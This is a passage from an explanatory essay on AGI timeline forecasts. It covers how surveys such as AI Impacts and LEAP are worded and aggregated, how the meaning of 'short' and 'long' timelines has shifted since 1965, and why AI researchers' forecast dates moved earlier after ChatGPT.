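| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

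The overall probability passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. Someone who reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore places the panel's median seven or eight years too early.

Strictly speaking, though, the calculation is valid only for one person's answers. The expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date are probably different people, so multiplying their answers may give a view that nobody on the panel holds. Here is an invented example with a panel of three.

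| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | AGI by 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' overall probabilities is 20%. Multiplying the medians works when the panellists rank in the same order on both questions, so that whoever is most confident of AGI this century also expects it soonest. That seems plausible for most real panels, and the late 2050s may well be about right for LEAP. To confirm this, the institute would have to multiply the two probabilities for each expert and then take the median.

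Other conditions are harder to remove. In a later 2026 update, AI Futures Project said that all its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, for example. To make such a forecast unconditional, a reader needs the probability of a slowdown and a forecast for the case with one. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2029 is 50% at full speed and 10% with a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance of AGI by 2029 is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. The group gives only the full-speed forecast because it considers this more informative than guessing how much politics will delay AI development.

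The group also admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some authors had explicitly assumed the opposite. The medians in the table of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts may therefore rest on somewhat different assumptions, even though they are for the same milestone.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

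The forecast date from a survey depends partly on how the question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. The other half gave the probability of each milestone happening within given numbers of years. The two methods should produce the same probability curve, but Adamczewski found that people gave systematically later forecasts when the question named the years.

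The difference is large for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Among respondents asked to estimate years for given probabilities, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those asked to estimate probabilities for given years, the median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The second group therefore put both the 10% and 50% points twice as far away. Counting from 2023, the 50% date was 2043 for the first group and 2063 for the second, although both had read the same definition.

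Part of the reason may be that someone who doubts a milestone will ever be reached can answer 0% when asked about particular years, but has no good answer when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%. When asked about automating every occupation, some respondents seem to have dealt with this by entering enormous numbers. The median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

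Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" because of these effects, and might object to describing the spread of answers as disagreement. AI Futures Project concluded that most of the experts hadn't thought much about forecasting AGI. Either way, a difference of one or two years between survey medians means little unless the questions were identical.

### Turning many answers into one curve

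AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, so a curve can match two points exactly but usually not three. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method treated this as an error of about ten percentage points, but the curve reduced the chance of it taking longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in five thousand.

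Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits to answers of this type were extremely poor, and replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable, but the choice of curve matters to anyone studying individual respondents.

How analysts combine the curves matters much more. For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probability that the milestone has been reached. Adamczewski took the median instead. If three people give 5%, 10% and 90% for a certain year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. One confident person can change the mean a lot, but the median here would still be 10% if that person had said 11%.

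The table shows how these choices affect the survey's main results. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL) is 2110, compared with the published 2116.

| Question | Method of combining | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (tasks) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (occupations) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

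Two analyses of the same survey thus put the chance of automation by the late 2040s at about 50% and 20%. Most of that difference comes from including the occupations question. The 80% dates show the effect of averaging. The mean for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance at any date. Their answers don't hold down the median once most respondents are confident.

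It isn't obvious which method is right. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it for mathematical convenience, because it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities at each date or dates at each probability. Some researchers prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is more sensitive to extreme answers. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric result zero, and many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%.

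No average describes the respondents' FAOL forecasts very well, because few of them gave probabilities near the middle. When Adamczewski plotted their probabilities for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster was near zero and another was near 100%.

Published graphs can hide how much respondents disagree. AI Impacts draws a 95% confidence band around its average curve, which shows how precisely the survey estimates the average and is narrow because the sample is large. A band containing 95% of the respondents' own curves would cover almost the whole graph. Adamczewski therefore recommends reporting the middle half of opinion, which for automation by 2048 ran from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. If there is room for only one sentence, Adamczewski recommends giving the 20% and 80% dates and leaving out the median year.

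### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's organisers first reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected the description because the figure was an expected share of the panel's votes. In an election, an analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that candidate has a 90% chance of winning. An expected vote share would equal the probability of an outcome only if the voters were sure to be unanimous and correct.

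Some members of a real panel would misjudge which scenario had happened, and this tends to raise the figure for unlikely scenarios. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance. She might also think that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 15% would choose the rapid scenario even if it didn't. She should then expect a share of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%. An answer close to the panel's average of 23% can therefore come from someone whose probability is less than half that. It could also come from someone whose probability is higher, and readers can't tell which from the published average.

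According to the institute's corrected wording, which a reader quoted under *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording is clumsier than the original and can't be shortened to a probability.

### Whose belief is it?

A forecaster's date may be the output of a model, the forecaster's own judgement, or a judgement adjusted for other people's views. AI Futures Project publishes the raw output of its model next to each author's "all-things-considered" forecast. In December 2025 the model, run with Lifland's settings, gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mostly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

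Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Adjustments sometimes make the dates earlier. In January 2026, Lifland's date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the effects of automating hardware research and the wider economy.

Deferring to other people also changes a forecaster's figure. One input to the group's 2026 forecasts is how quickly AI's boost to programmers is growing. Kokotajlo read the evidence as suggesting that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought it was growing more slowly.

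Adjusting a forecast toward other well-informed people's opinions is sensible for someone making a decision, because those opinions are evidence and a forecaster who ignores them will usually be overconfident. But the adjusted forecasts can mislead a reader who treats them as independent. Suppose three people's own analyses point to 2030, 2040 and 2050. If each of them fully defers to the group average before publishing, all three will say 2040, and their apparent consensus will contain no more information than the original three forecasts. A survey is more informative when people give their own views, while a government official asking one adviser should want the view that takes everyone else into account. Forecasters can help by giving both.

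### A checklist for timeline claims

Prominent claims often leave out something basic. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to ask what probability the company was giving it. Phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50%, and the company's statements weren't consistent on the point. A reader can properly compare a timeline claim with others if it includes the following:

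- the event, and the rule for deciding that it has happened
- the date on which the forecaster made the forecast, since some forecasters move their medians by more than a year within a few months
- at least two percentiles, such as the 10% and 50% dates, with any modal year clearly labelled as a mode
- the chance that the event never happens, or doesn't happen within the period the forecast covers
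- any conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown, and how likely the forecaster thinks they are to hold
- whether the figure is one person's belief, a model's output or a summary of a group, and how far the forecaster has deferred to others
- for a group, the wording of the question, the method of combining the answers and the range of opinion

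## What has counted as a "short" timeline?

People often leave out these details and just call their timelines "short" or "long", but neither word has a fixed meaning. In 1965, a leading researcher could predict human-level AI within twenty years without much risk to their reputation. By 2016, predicting it within twenty years was bold, and by 2025 a well-known sceptic was doing so.

### The first predictions

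In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists a prediction from that year by the mathematician I. J. Good, who expected an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

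Nobody needed to call these timelines short, because there was no established later date to compare them with. Simon's twenty years ended in 1985, when machines still could not do most human work. By then the British government had cut its AI funding after a damning 1973 review, and many researchers had become wary of naming dates. Some still named them, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 pointed to 2010.

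### When twenty years was bold

Researchers were still cautious in 2016, when Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the field's main scientific society when superintelligence would arrive. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, and only 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years. Another 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Superintelligence is a harder target than human-level AI, so the fellows may have expected human-level AI sooner. But opinion depended heavily on who was asked. Nearly half of the 60 respondents to a survey at a 2011 conference for people working on AGI expected AGI before 2030.

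In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra recalls that a decade ago, people arguing about AI risk disagreed over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Twenty years was still the usual threshold in 2020, when Bergal used "soon" to mean within the next 20 years in the conference talk *Reasons you might think human level AI soon is unlikely*. Cotra's own report came out that year, and many people came to compare their own forecasts with its median, which was near 2050.

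### The 2021 dispute over the labels

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo asked users of the forum LessWrong with "long" timelines, by which he meant 20 years or more, *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this use of "long" "implicitly privileges a pretty radical position" and might make readers think experts agreed on it. Ngo pointed out that Cotra's report, the most thorough study available, had a median about 35 years away and gave a 35% chance of more than 50 years. By that standard, someone who expected AGI in 25 years was on the early side.

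Kokotajlo replied that the same objection applied to calling ten years "short", since that also assumes a later date is normal. Among the people whose views he respected, medians ranged from about 2 to 40 years away, which puts 20 years near the middle. He offered to replace both words with numbers. Ngo agreed, and Kokotajlo edited his question to say "20+ year" and "<10 year" timelines and recommended that everyone else do the same.

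They also disagreed about how social pressure was affecting the dates. Ngo was worried about an information cascade, in which a view spreads without new evidence because people adopt what others seem to believe. Kokotajlo thought cascades were making dates later, because people with early dates risked looking crazy and often kept quiet. In a poll on his post, people's own views had notably earlier dates than their views after taking other opinions into account. He called this weak evidence, and the respondents had chosen to take part.

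Social pressure could also work in the direction Ngo feared. Matthew Barnett had come to be seen as "a long AI timelines guy" after offering to bet against people with short timelines. In December 2022, his *Updating my AI timelines* gave a new, earlier median for transformative AI of about 2047, with a mode around 2035. ChatGPT had helped persuade him that language models could reason reliably through many steps, and a forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037. He had also cut his estimate of the delay from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. Another reason he gave was that almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates. He said he had allowed for the bandwagon effect, but readers can't tell how much other people's views changed his forecast.

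Barnett expected his new date to "still appear too long to many people". Only a year and a half earlier, Ngo had defended a median some years after 2047 as the best-supported figure.

### From decades to months

People who forecast later dates came under more pressure after ChatGPT. In Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blogger still working on a forecast expected AGI to take decades but felt it was "foolhardy" to say so, because AI kept doing things soon after people had confidently declared them a long way off. By late 2024, people on LessWrong were using "very short" to mean about five years or less.

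Company leaders also brought their dates forward. According to *The Case for AGI by 2030*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, changed his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to probably three to five years in January 2025. Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025) that powerful AI was likely to arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

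Some people now measure short timelines in months. Cotra writes that even people who are fairly sceptical of catastrophe often have timelines "like ten years or five years or negative two months". The last figure is a joke, but some people do think AGI is already here, as an article in *Nature* argued in February 2026. Toby Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, told Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues said that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, which meant within 14 months.

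Part of this shift may come from a change in the event being forecast. According to Planned Obsolescence, people who expect AGI in a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version of it.

### Toner's essay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave the best-known account of the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). She argued that even people known for forecasting late dates now expected human-level AI fairly soon.

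Before ChatGPT, as Toner describes it, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. Safety research, international agreement on which systems were too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies could all take years or decades, so they wanted to start right away. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced in the next 30 years or so, and wanted people to work on the harms of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance.

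Toner considers the debate sensible but doesn't say which side was right. If advanced AI was more than 30 years away, early preparation might well have been wasted. People with short timelines had to do most of the arguing. Toner's example is a 2016 post in which Karnofsky used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

Toner argued that by 2025, industry leaders and traditional sceptics were all giving dates roughly 3 to 20 years away. At the early end, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Many long-time sceptics were talking about 10 or 20 years. In June 2025, the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) reported that some of its guests put AGI 2 years away and others 20.

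A "long" timeline in 2025 was therefore about as long as a short one had been before ChatGPT. Toner argues that this removes the old reason for waiting, since "even the skeptical view implies we're in for a wild decade or two". She wants work to start now on measuring what AI can do, understanding how it works and keeping it under control, and she wants more technical expertise in government.

The evidence from sceptics is weaker than it looks because some of their dates are only lower limits. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has said that by "very far" he means several years and perhaps not decades, which fits Toner's account well. But he has also said that human-level AI would arrive in five to ten years only if everything went right, which it almost certainly won't, and that it will take "at least a decade and probably much more". Someone who says "at least a decade" could have a median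 forecast of 2040 or 2080.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay also questioned whose timelines had become short, and thought the change was confined to "tech circles". The commenter recalled that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but added that people in technology might not know much physics. What AI has since done in mathematics makes the physicists' answer look less plausible, but the point about Toner's sample is a good one. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 is later than any date in Toner's range.

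A reader of the original essay cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. This is less of a problem for Toner because the researchers were judging current approaches, and someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea may still expect that idea within ten years.

### People with later dates

In 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, set out one of the most detailed cases for a later date. His median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, in 2045. Erdil noted that most people in the world would consider this "quite aggressive", while people in AI often treated 1 to 10 years as a "default position" that others had to argue against.

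Erdil considered how long the AI industry would take to earn roughly $20 trillion a year, which is what employers worldwide pay for work that people could do from home. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But very fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth rate fell by a factor of ten. Erdil also doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development without far more computing power and data. Even so, he gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

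Erdil's date is later than most in the field, but it has moved earlier. In 2023 he, Cotra and Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives their medians as 2073 for Erdil, 2036 for Cotra and 2027 for Kokotajlo. By 2025 Erdil's date had moved about 28 years earlier. The gap between him and Kokotajlo shrank from 46 years to about 17, almost entirely because Erdil's date moved, although their 2025 dates are for slightly different events. His case supports Toner's claim better than the idea that sceptics stood firm. In 2026 Forethought was still using 2045 as its main example of a long timeline.

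The views of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing existential risk, have been steadier. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075, because he thought researchers still lacked some of the necessary ideas. After *AI 2027* came out, he still argued, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, that AGI isn't "extremely likely" within ten years. This claim is fairly modest, since someone with a median of 2032 could accept it.

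A bolder essay, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (October 2025), based its claim partly on the nonsense that language models sometimes produce and partly on the lack of visible effects on the economy. AI's results in research mathematics have since weakened the first argument but not the second.

### Short compared with what?

People most often call a timeline short when it is shorter than what others expect. For example, someone who predicted in 2016 that AGI would arrive in 2036 would have had a much shorter timeline than most AI researchers at the time. If she still predicted 2036 in 2026, her date would be later than the AI Futures Project's and 14 years earlier than the LEAP median, so some people would call her timeline long and others short.

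This comparison also affects who has to justify their forecasts. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky had to answer readers who reacted to his forecasts with "that's too wild". By 2025, Erdil felt he had to defend a date twenty years away. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, notes that people once rejected early dates because they seemed to rest on hunches and fragile chains of argument. He shares some of that caution but is no longer sure it favours late dates.

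A timeline can also be short compared with the time a project needs. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, so an eight-year timeline leaves enough time for a book but covers only a small part of a career. Laws can be slow too. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that California took until September 2025 to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Amodei wants to begin with transparency and use what it reveals to write stricter rules, but he also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which is short for his plan regardless of how it compares with other forecasts. Clark had the opposite worry, about policies that would make sense only if AI arrived soon, and said he had so far argued for measures that would be useful either way.

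Some people use "short" and "long" to describe how their own forecasts have changed. Kokotajlo's timeline "lengthened" after *AI 2027* came out, but his forecast was still among the earliest in the debate.

Someone with a short timeline to AGI may still expect a long delay before its effects, and Cotra thinks different views about this delay explain much of the remaining disagreement about risk. Some people expect AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists to produce centuries' worth of new technology within months. Others expect this to take several years, because AI would first have to automate physical work too, including chipmaking. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or merely not to slow down.

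### Should forecasters use only numbers?

Kokotajlo and Ngo's agreement didn't catch on. Forethought observed in 2026 that people still usually frame the subject as a debate between short and long timelines. Numbers would help anyone reading an old forecast, especially calendar years such as "by 2035", because readers of an undated post can't tell when "within ten years" ends.

But "<10 year timelines" doesn't specify an event or a probability. In the 2021 discussion, one participant was counting the years until AI transforms the world, while Kokotajlo was counting the years until most preparation would come too late to help, a point he expected to come sooner. Saying "ten years" instead of "short" wouldn't have shown them this difference.

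Ord prefers to say that most people should have "broad" timelines, since even Kokotajlo gives about a 10% chance that TED-AI takes more than 25 years. This is good advice for planning, but "broad" doesn't work well as a label because it describes both Ord's and Kokotajlo's distributions, whose medians are eight years apart.

The term "short timeline" is still useful when the forecaster defines it. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* defines it as transformative AI within ten years, by 2035, so a reader can check whether any forecast qualifies. A comparison such as "too short to pass a law" is also clear enough. Without a definition or a comparison, a reader has to know when the forecaster was writing and for whom to understand what "short" means.

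| Period | Short | Long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | No label, though Simon gave 20 years and Good 35 | No label | Timelines Wiki |
| Mid-2010s | 10 to 20 years | More than 30 years, or over a century | Toner; Planned Obsolescence |
| 2020 | "Soon" meant within 20 years | No label | Bergal |
| 2021 | About 10 years | 20 years or more, which Ngo disputed | *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away* |
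| Late 2022 | 5 to 15 years | About 25 years, to many readers | *Updating my AI timelines* |
| Late 2024 | "Very short" meant five years or less | No agreed figure | Usage on LessWrong |
| 2025 | Up to 10 years | About 20 years | Convergence Analysis; Erdil |
| 2026 | From months to 10 years | About 20 years | Planned Obsolescence; Forethought |

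## How have AI researchers' survey answers changed?

Barnett and Erdil both brought their dates forward after ChatGPT came out, but each had spent far more time on forecasting than most people who build AI systems. Surveys show that the rest of the field also brought its dates forward, mostly in the fourteen months between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

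In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years of AI research, and its organisers asked the audience how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The organisers didn't publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them while preparing their own survey.

They contacted 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The invitations went to four groups with quite different attitudes to the subject.

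| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
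| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises this sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and because the AGI group had the highest response rate and typically gave earlier dates. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, and its median is the same as the overall median. Readers who distrust that group's answers can instead use the median for the most-cited authors, which is ten years later.

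People who think the question is silly may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, refused to fill in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, and three did. Two of these were among the most-cited authors, and both expected HLMI sooner than that group's median. This is mildly reassuring, but three people are too few to show what the other 376 non-respondents thought.

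The survey's 90% date is less representative than its 50% date. When asked for the year by which they saw a 90% chance of HLMI, 28 people ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from the median. The published date of 2075 therefore describes only the respondents who thought HLMI would almost certainly arrive one day. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date, so excluding them made little difference.

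### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, contacting 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them replied. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts again surveyed researchers who had published at these conferences. In October 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, so it received almost four times as many responses as in 2022, even though a slightly smaller share of people replied.

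The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, again researchers who had published at top venues. AI Impacts released the results in 2026 and described the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner than we thought" suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again, though it could refer to particular tasks. The summary on the AI Impacts website gives no date for HLMI or FAOL.

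| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (easier definition) | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

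The original paper put FAOL 122 years away in 2016, which gives 2138, but Grace and colleagues now give 2136.

The HLMI date fell unevenly from 2061 to 2047. It moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved enormously over that period. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. The new respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, much earlier than the 2016 respondents had, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may have been the reason. Better language models therefore seem to have changed researchers' expectations about AI writing long before they changed the HLMI date.

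### How large was the shift in 2023?

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. The time remaining fell by about 35% in both cases, from about 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL. Part of each drop is the year or so that passed between the surveys.

The 10% date for HLMI moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027, but this was also a large change because the date had been just seven years away. Researchers seem to have shortened the whole distribution, and the later dates moved by the most years because they were further away.

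Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023. Researchers moved their expected dates for 21 tasks earlier and for 11 later, and the average date moved one year earlier. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so a one-year shift, added to the time that had passed between surveys, was a significant part of the wait. For example, if a task was eight years away in 2022 and its expected date then moved one year earlier, it was less than six years away by October 2023, which shortened the wait by more than a quarter.

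Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast dates later for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey and earlier for the other three. They also expected surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automated later than before, but AI researchers sooner. Yet they moved the date for HLMI 14 years earlier, which is odd because HLMI requires machines to do every task. Respondents may have learned from missed dates on specific tasks but judged HLMI by their general impression of the field. Or they may have been too optimistic about easy tasks and too pessimistic about hard ones. In either case, they don't appear to have reached the HLMI date by adding up their views about particular tasks.

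### Was it ChatGPT?

Judging by the timing, ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably caused the shift. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. By the time the next one opened on 5 October 2023, researchers had been using ChatGPT for ten months and its more capable successor, GPT-4, for about half a year. The forecast date moved 13 years between those two surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six.

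In the same period, prominent researchers also signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Respondents might have been reacting to the mood around AI as much as to what it could do, which is the bandwagon effect Ngo had worried about.

Some of the survey's other answers count against the idea that general alarm led researchers to expect HLMI sooner. Alarm should also have made them more worried about the outcome, but the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. The median respondent in both years gave an "even chance" that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct.

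Grace and colleagues also asked people whether their own area of AI had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. These answers give less support to the ChatGPT explanation, since one might expect a bigger rise from 2022 if ChatGPT had convinced most researchers that progress was speeding up. But the question was about each person's own area, and a specialist in robot arms could have been astonished by ChatGPT without seeing any change in robot arms.

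### Different people or random variation?

The 2023 survey covered six venues and the 2022 survey only two, so researchers from the added venues might have given earlier dates. In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* and found that every forecast differed significantly by conference. People at a conference devoted to human-level AI were the most optimistic.

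AI Impacts added mainstream venues to its survey, but 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences in the earlier survey. Grace and colleagues report that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The added venues therefore can't explain much of the shift.

Random variation doesn't explain the change either. Grace and colleagues compared the two years using Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers in each group before comparing the averages, so that a few dates thousands of years away don't distort the result. For HLMI, p = 0.0001, meaning that if researchers' views hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one pair of surveys in 10,000. For FAOL it was about one in 200. The tests covered only the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, but answers from the other half,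 who gave probabilities for fixed years, also suggest that forecasts moved earlier. In 2023 this second group put HLMI 34 years away, which is still sooner than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022.

The size of the FAOL shift is less certain than its direction. The forecast date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, leaving it only 20 years earlier than in 2016. Dates this distant also depend heavily on the fitted curves. The date of 2164 from the 2022 survey may have been unusually late, which would make the 2023 shift look larger than the actual change in opinion.

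In 2023, 85% of the people invited didn't reply. Response rates this low are common in large surveys of specialists, but those who answer may still differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views about AI's future wouldn't be especially likely to take part. They found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts or worriers probably didn't dominate the sample.

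A bias that was the same in both years would also make the dates wrong but leave the change between them about right. For example, if people who expected early dates were twice as likely to reply in both years, 2060 and 2047 would both be too early. To produce the shift, the bias would have had to change within fourteen months. ChatGPT might have caused such a change by making people who were excited about AI more willing to answer, but the response rate barely moved and the invitation contained little that would have attracted them.

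The best explanation is therefore that researchers really changed their minds about HLMI, mostly because of language models' new abilities. The evidence that they changed their minds is much stronger than the evidence for why.

### Disagreement within the field

Although the median had moved, researchers still disagreed widely in 2023, and many may not have realised it. The middle half of their estimates of the chance of automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

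Some of the disagreement is regional. In 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The gap has since narrowed, but in 2023 respondents whose first degree was from Asia still expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. No one has a good explanation for the difference, but it means the headline date depends partly on where the conferences' authors come from.

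In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A reader cited this figure against Toner, but it is a judgement about current methods and is compatible with a date such as 2047. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach, since researchers might disagree about whether the further training that models now receive is scaling or a new idea.

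The AAAI result is more of a problem for anyone who expects AGI within two or three years, because there would be little time to find another approach if scaling failed. Many staff at the leading AI companies expect it about that soon, and interviews from the same year help explain why they and academics disagree so much.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviewers asked about AI that could do AI research, which is close to the SAR milestone. Most interviewees described a similar route to it, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of the research.

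The researchers disagreed about how hard the last steps would be. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles that would need new ideas. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with the rare ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and described it as a huge search through the choices that affect a model's performance.

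Field and colleagues found several possible reasons for the split:

- Company researchers had watched the systems improve from the inside and had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong.
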